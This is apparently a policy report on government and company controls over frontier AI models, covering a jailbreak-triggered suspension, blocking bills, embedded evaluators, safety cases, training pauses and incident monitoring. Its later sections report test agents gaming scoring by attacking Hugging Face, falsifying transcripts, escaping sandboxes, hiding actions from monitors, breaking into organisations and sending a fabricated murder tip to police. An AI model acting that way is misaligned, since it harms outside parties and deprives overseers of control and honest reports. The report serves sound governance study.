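Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds the same day. The company had seen the jailbreak produce only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic also pointed out that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that companies would have to stop releasing frontier models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

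Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), GPT-5.5 and several other models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending software normally ask.

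A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An official said other models did not worry the administration in the same way because they were below the level of Mythos. On this view, the exploit mattered less than the stronger abilities that the safeguards restricted.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

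The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It ended the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

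### Speed, evidence and the cost of error

The government took about a day to get the model offline after Amazon's first call. Few licensing hearings or lawsuits could move as fast. But it took another 18 days to lift the controls, even though Anthropic had disputed the evidence from the start.

The case also supports having some power to act after release. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within three days of launch. A licensing authority might well have approved Fable 5, since the government had notice of the release and apparently raised no objection.

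The directive's legal basis suited the danger poorly because it restricted users by nationality rather than by what they wanted to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in California. In effect, the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American planning a cyberattack could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital's security team would have lost access.

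Whether the suspension was worth its cost depends on how much risk it removed. Suppose that it cost Anthropic and its customers C, and that a catastrophe would cost H. If the suspension cut the chance of a catastrophe by d, it was worthwhile when:

d × H > C

If C were $1 billion and H were $1 trillion, the suspension would have to cut the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a government might reasonably act on weak evidence.

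They also show why Anthropic's tests of other models mattered. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing that they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5, then d was close to zero and the suspension achieved almost nothing. It might have increased the risk, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair software also lost access to it. If the jailbreak was a first step towards the model's stronger abilities, a short suspension could have been justified. Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a more persistent attacker might have obtained.

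Governments and companies had no agreed way to settle that question. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on added capability.

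A mistake also loses the government some trust. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's control over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If more countries build their own frontier models, a later American order will cover a smaller share of these models.

### Four designs for a blocking power

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a fair and transparent process. The European Union already has such a statute, and three proposals are under discussion in Washington.

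| Design | Who decides | Grounds | Limits and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | Breach of the rules on general-purpose models, or serious concern about systemic risk | No fixed time limit; EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of a catastrophe in a single incident | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days; federal court reviews final orders |
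| Senate draft, unpublished | Federal government, with the extent of its power undecided | Model judged unsafe | Developer can go to federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, unpublished | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe from one of three causes | Judge decides before the model is suspended |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine. The Commission can also hold talks with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding. This procedure would be better suited to a dispute over whether safeguards are adequate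 than to an emergency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is designed for emergencies. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

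In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning and before completing a technical assessment. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But the Secretary could appoint the official running the hearing, and until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A suspension as long as Fable 5's could therefore begin and end without a judge considering the evidence.

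The bill would also limit what counts as a danger by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic might have wanted a different limit in June, because under this one, proof that rival models could do the same thing would not automatically end the case.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop an action taken by another route. The clause would discourage a repeat of June but might not prevent one, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could cite a lesser threat to national security and use export controls again.

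Much less is known about the Senate draft. Stan reported in September that it would let the government block the release of certain advanced models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The same bill would include the duty of care that negotiators have discussed, which is a duty to design against catastrophe. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

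In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could do so only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The reported list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

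No other federal agency could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction after what happened in June, though even before drafting the bill it had supported a power to block models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge would add a check that was missing in June. US courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so this need not cause much delay, but the judge would have to assess a difficult technical dispute just as quickly.

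Both American bills rely partly on outside evaluators to report dangers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire evaluators, who would have the same deadline. Under that bill, the Secretary of Commerce could also act without waiting for an evaluator.

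### After the midterm elections

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

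Trahan is now rewriting it. On 19 November she published a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

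Obernolte hopes House Republicans can still pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill described in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) would establish CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year. Neither provision appears in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down, so a new blocking power would probably need either his agreement or substantial Republican support. The Senate draft also faces new leadership, because Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda or its Commerce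 Committee.

### Three models to block

A blocking power works best against a dangerous closed model, because the developer can switch the model off on its own servers. k, the number of actors with access, then falls to the number inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend internal use as well. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but attackers elsewhere could still use it, and a pandemic they started would spread to Europe. Licensing could keep the number of people with access small from the beginning, if the authority recognised the danger in time.

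The effect of blocking an open-weight model depends almost entirely on whether the government acts before release. In the earlier illustration, a thousand dangerous actors with access produced a 63% chance of a catastrophe within a year. If they have already downloaded the model, an order that stops further downloads does not lower that chance.

The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not cover a stranger running a copy at home. A developer with no business in the United States could also ignore it. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models.

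The American proposals with known criteria would not help with a popular chatbot that harms a small share of its users. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot with 1.2 billion users contributed to one death a year per 10 million users. That would be 120 deaths a year, more than twice the number in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. But the deaths would occur in 120 separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not on the bill's list of dangers. Anthropic's list would also exclude the chatbot, and the Senate's duty of care concerns catastrophic risks.

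The EU could do more, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health from a model with very wide reach. But withdrawing the chatbot would take it away from everyone it helps. Requiring the developer to fix how the chatbot answers medical questions would usually make more sense, and Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for this. A licensing authority could require evidence of a low failure rate before release, much as a drug regulator does, but rare failures would be as hard for it to find as for any other tester.

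### Would the power keep growing?

Kapoor and Narayanan object that a policy of restricting access has to keep expanding to work. If a government blocks a dangerous closed model, attackers can switch to open-weight models, so the government has to restrict those too. As training gets cheaper, it has to supervise more developers, and eventually even paid access.

Events in June gave them some support. Within ten days, the United States went from a voluntary review scheme to a compulsory shutdown. An official then told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, which a person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Congress had not voted on any of this.

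Some lawmakers want to go further. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down after certain catastrophic incidents.

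Supporters of a law can reply that the government can block models without one. It did so in June with export controls, without publishing its evidence or setting an end date. A statute with deadlines, written reasons and court review would give it less discretion than it had then. Supporters can also point out that the government lifted the controls, although Lutnick's warning probably still influences what Anthropic releases.

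Another reply is that a temporary block can still be useful. If only one company has a dangerous capability, suspending its model gives others time to prepare, even if rivals catch up later. This argument works for a short suspension of a closed model, but it doesn't address Kapoor and Narayanan's point about what happens once open-weight models have the same capability.

The FRONTIER Act has one direct safeguard against expansion. Officials could raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so covering smaller models would take another vote in Congress. As a result, an emergency order generally could not stop a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations. If such a model appeared, Congress would face the kind of pressure to extend the law that Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

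## Which instruments reach a model before it is released?

A government that controls only a model's release can do nothing about harm the model causes during training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such incidents in 2026, in which AI agents under test reached other organisations' computer systems.

### Incidents without customers

On 8 July, OpenAI started a series of hacking tests on several models, including an internal one. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

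Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. METR studied the agents' behaviour, not the effects on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion that began as another company's test.

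These agents shared what they learned and divided up the work, and within three days most of the agents using the message board had joined the attack. They were far from the independent actors that the formula for capability-triggered risk assumes.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that there had been four such cases by the end of September.

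Anthropic then searched more of its records and disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October. Its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account of a murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter stopped the message before any detective saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), and Anthropic took more than two months to notice.

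Anthropic wrote that these later cases had "minimal real-world impact", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. That seems fair for the visa forms and the false tip, but not for the earlier break-ins. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them suffered damage.

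Rules on particular uses have little effect on a model before its release. The EU's high-risk duties, for example, depend on a provider that puts a system on the market and a deployer that uses it. The formula for adoption-scaled risk would put the harm at zero, because a model under test has no users. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, but only after the intrusion. Requiring approval before release would not have helped either, since some of these models were not candidates for release and others, such as Haiku 4.5, were already on sale.

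### Legal duties before release

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these risks, normally every three months.

The company carries out the assessment, and state officials see only the summary. An alarming result does not oblige the company to stop. If the company breaks the promises in its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty covers only risks that meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic. None of the 2026 cases came close to meeting it, so they would be useful in such an assessment for what they suggested about worse cases.

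Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code requires signatories to assess systemic risks. The European Commission can investigate and fine developers. But the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

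The coverage can be narrow. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework applies OpenAI's risk process to models released outside the company and only "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

Whether an instrument reaches a model before release depends largely on what counts as internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates a research stage, in which the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. The Hugging Face attack began in the research stage, so a rule limited to internal deployment in this sense would not have covered it.

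Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent audits. Unlike a summary sent to the state, an audit can test a company's account of itself. It can help before release only if the auditor can examine training and internal use and someone is responsible for acting on the findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn about these procedures by questioning the model alone. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point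 about timing is hard to dispute.

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

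This goes well beyond an arrangement from March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text. A reviewer in that position mostly judges whether the company's argument is coherent, while a team inside the company can also look for evidence that the company left out or never noticed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a later risk report, needs approval to publish.

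OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

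A trial over the summer suggests that inside access is useful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public received only a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

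The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand long transcripts to review and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should determine whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

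Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

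If METR or Apollo finds something alarming, it can tell the company and, within agreed limits, the public. Neither can order the company to stop a training run. The main pressure on the company comes from its own staff, its directors and the prospect of bad publicity.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A reviewer can reject the whole argument if one essential part fails.

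On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving this step much earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for a reactor or an aircraft, and describes true safety cases as a goal it is working towards.

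Apollo's assignment at OpenAI gives an idea of what such a case might contain. Apollo will examine four claims about whether a model could secretly work against its developer:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- the model has not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts proves little if a model can hide its reasoning. The record may also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

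OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A bad finding can stop a model from advancing. However, the people who decide all belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation, whereas a nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator.

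Some evidence suggests that internal review can lead a company to make a costly decision. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. The cancellation protected customers but did not remove the risk inside the company.

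### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

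The accord therefore applies before release, and it specifically covers models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways. But Mascellino notes that it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and readers will struggle to compare different companies' reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might make the reports easier to compare.

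A public promise can still have some legal weight. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, and a company that signed the accord and ignored it might face a similar accusation. The signatories also expect that governments may turn the four layers into law.

The accord fits risks triggered by capability much better than harm that grows with use. The dangers it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems. An evaluator with access to training data could find out before release whether a developer was rewarding a chatbot for keeping lonely teenagers talking. Evaluators could easily miss this cause of harm that grows with use if they only had short conversations with the finished model. But they would have to look for it, and so far the published assignments mostly concern weapons,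 sabotage and loss of control.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused twice in less than two months. The first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and moved resources to safety work. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

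The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection.

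The pause produced useful repairs, but OpenAI decided for itself when they were good enough, and no law required it to get anyone else's agreement. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents.

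These pauses came only months after Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had promised to halt development if safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore lets Anthropic continue development in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest and a firm promise would matter most.

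A simple example shows what a company can achieve by pausing alone. Suppose three developers are each about to start a training run with a 1% chance of a serious escape. These numbers are illustrative. The chance of at least one escape is:

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%

If one developer pauses and the other two continue, the chance falls to about 2%. The developer that pauses bears the whole commercial cost, while two thirds of the danger remains.

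OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November, when it called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. It cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do.

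OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training compute doesn't capture those gains either. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

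Voluntary action has so far worked best where a company had suffered an embarrassing incident and could fix the cause within weeks. Companies have allowed outsiders access, admitted failures and given up some revenue, and critics of self-regulation should not dismiss these steps. But voluntary promises do not restrain developers that have not made them, and nobody has tested them against a problem that would take a year to fix while a rival pulled ahead. For a danger on that scale, an evaluator would need to be able to report a bad finding to someone besides the company's board. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would be the Commerce Department.

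## Can monitoring and incident reports warn of a dangerous capability in time?

Monitoring works best when many people use a product, each failure does limited harm, and someone can recognise a failure when it happens. Medicines often meet these conditions. Drug regulators have spent decades learning to find side effects too rare to show up in trials, and AI companies face a similar problem with failures too rare to show up in tests.

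### Finding a signal among many users

Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects. Regulators can't turn these directly into a rate of harm, because many cases go unreported and some patients would have fallen ill anyway. They compare proportions instead. Suppose that 3% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, while the figure for all other drugs is 0.5%:

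3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and a statistical test rules out chance. Analysts then read the individual cases and look for other explanations, such as news coverage that prompted more people to report.

This method is good at spotting unusual illnesses and much worse at spotting an increase in common ones. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a clinical trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks were already common among the older people who took it, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug. Suicides that a chatbot contributed to could go unnoticed in the same way unless researchers compared heavy chatbot users with similar people who don't use one.

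Some AI failures are much easier to see. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April, began withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored the old version within about a day. ChatGPT then had roughly 500 million weekly users, and few manufacturers could replace a faulty product for that many people so quickly.

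OpenAI later explained how it had missed the problem. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. People who tried the new version before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it released the update. User approval, one of OpenAI's main measures, had improved as the problem got worse.

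Users would not have caught a subtler fault. Suppose an update raised the rate of bad medical advice from 1 to 1.5 in every 10,000 medical conversations. A developer that reviewed a million of these conversations would expect to find 150 bad answers instead of 100, and chance alone would usually shift the count by only about 10. But the developer would have to decide beforehand to look for bad medical advice, and would need a reliable way to recognise it. After three workshops and a literature review, the US standards agency NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems in use.

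It is hard to know how often organisations find their own failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Internal monitoring detected only 24 (5%) of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits exposed the rest. In 77.1% of cases, the study found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

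The missing evidence does not mean that anyone broke the law, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Companies may also have monitored their systems without reporting it. The researchers used software to search public accounts for keywords, so they could not distinguish undisclosed monitoring from no monitoring. A company that finds and fixes a problem without disclosing it may never appear in the database, which makes internal detection look rarer than it is.

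In the study, 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap follows from the study's method, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one clue to whether monitoring existed. They also excluded malicious misuse, so the study can't show whether anyone would notice an attacker using a model.

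### The race between a warning and a catastrophe

For a capability-triggered risk, society needs reports of precursor events, such as near misses with the same cause as the harm, because society can't wait for the harm to show up in the data.

Suppose that catastrophes arrive at an average rate c and precursors at a rate a, and that someone reports a fraction q of the precursors. Reported precursors then arrive at the rate q × a. If all these events happen independently and at steady rates, the chance that the catastrophe comes before the first report is its share of the combined rate:

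chance that the catastrophe comes first = c ÷ (c + q × a)

With 100 precursors for every catastrophe and 20% of them reported, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%.

| Precursors per catastrophe | Chance that the catastrophe comes first, with 20% reported | With all reported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% |

Better reporting always helps, but it can't make up for a shortage of precursors. If there is only one precursor for each catastrophe, even a perfect reporting system has no better than a 50% chance of giving warning in time.

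The formula also assumes that someone acts effectively on the first report. Officials may instead dismiss one odd event as a fluke. If they wait for five reports before acting, the 5% in the table rises to 22% (1 − (20 ÷ 21)^5), because the catastrophe could come before any of the five. Even if they act on the first report, the fix may take time. If it takes a year, and catastrophes happen once a decade on average, the chance of being too late rises from 5% to about 14%.

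### What makes precursors common or rare

Incidents have already given early warning of the danger from AI agents that exceed their instructions. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half affected an outside organisation. The article's writer, who co-founded a security company, believes the true number is probably over 80.

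Agent misbehavior is common partly because developers run so many agents, and because an agent doesn't need unusual skill to submit a form it shouldn't. The same causes could lead to much worse incidents once agents are more capable or have more access. But these incidents are little help in judging whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, because that danger has a different cause.

A sudden jump in capability leaves less time for smaller incidents to serve as a warning. AISI saw such a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its Zero Energy network. If attackers' tools improved that sharply from one model to the next, the public might see few minor break-ins before a serious one. Any warning would then have to come from tests like AISI's.

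Attackers also hide their failures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody identified the bacteria until years later. In June 1994 the cult killed eight people with sarin gas in the city of Matsumoto, and police at first suspected a local resident. Nine months later it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13. People had noticed both earlier attacks, but the authorities didn't understand them in time to stop the third.

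With AI agents, a company may not notice the precursor for months. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of the government's Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI had known about the breach for a month by then and sent the news to a general public inbox.

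Serious events could move much faster than that, as the Hugging Face attack did. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold too quickly for humans to respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for governments and companies to agree on emergency procedures in advance. Without them, the official who receives an urgent report may spend the first day working out whom to call.

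### What the law requires companies to report

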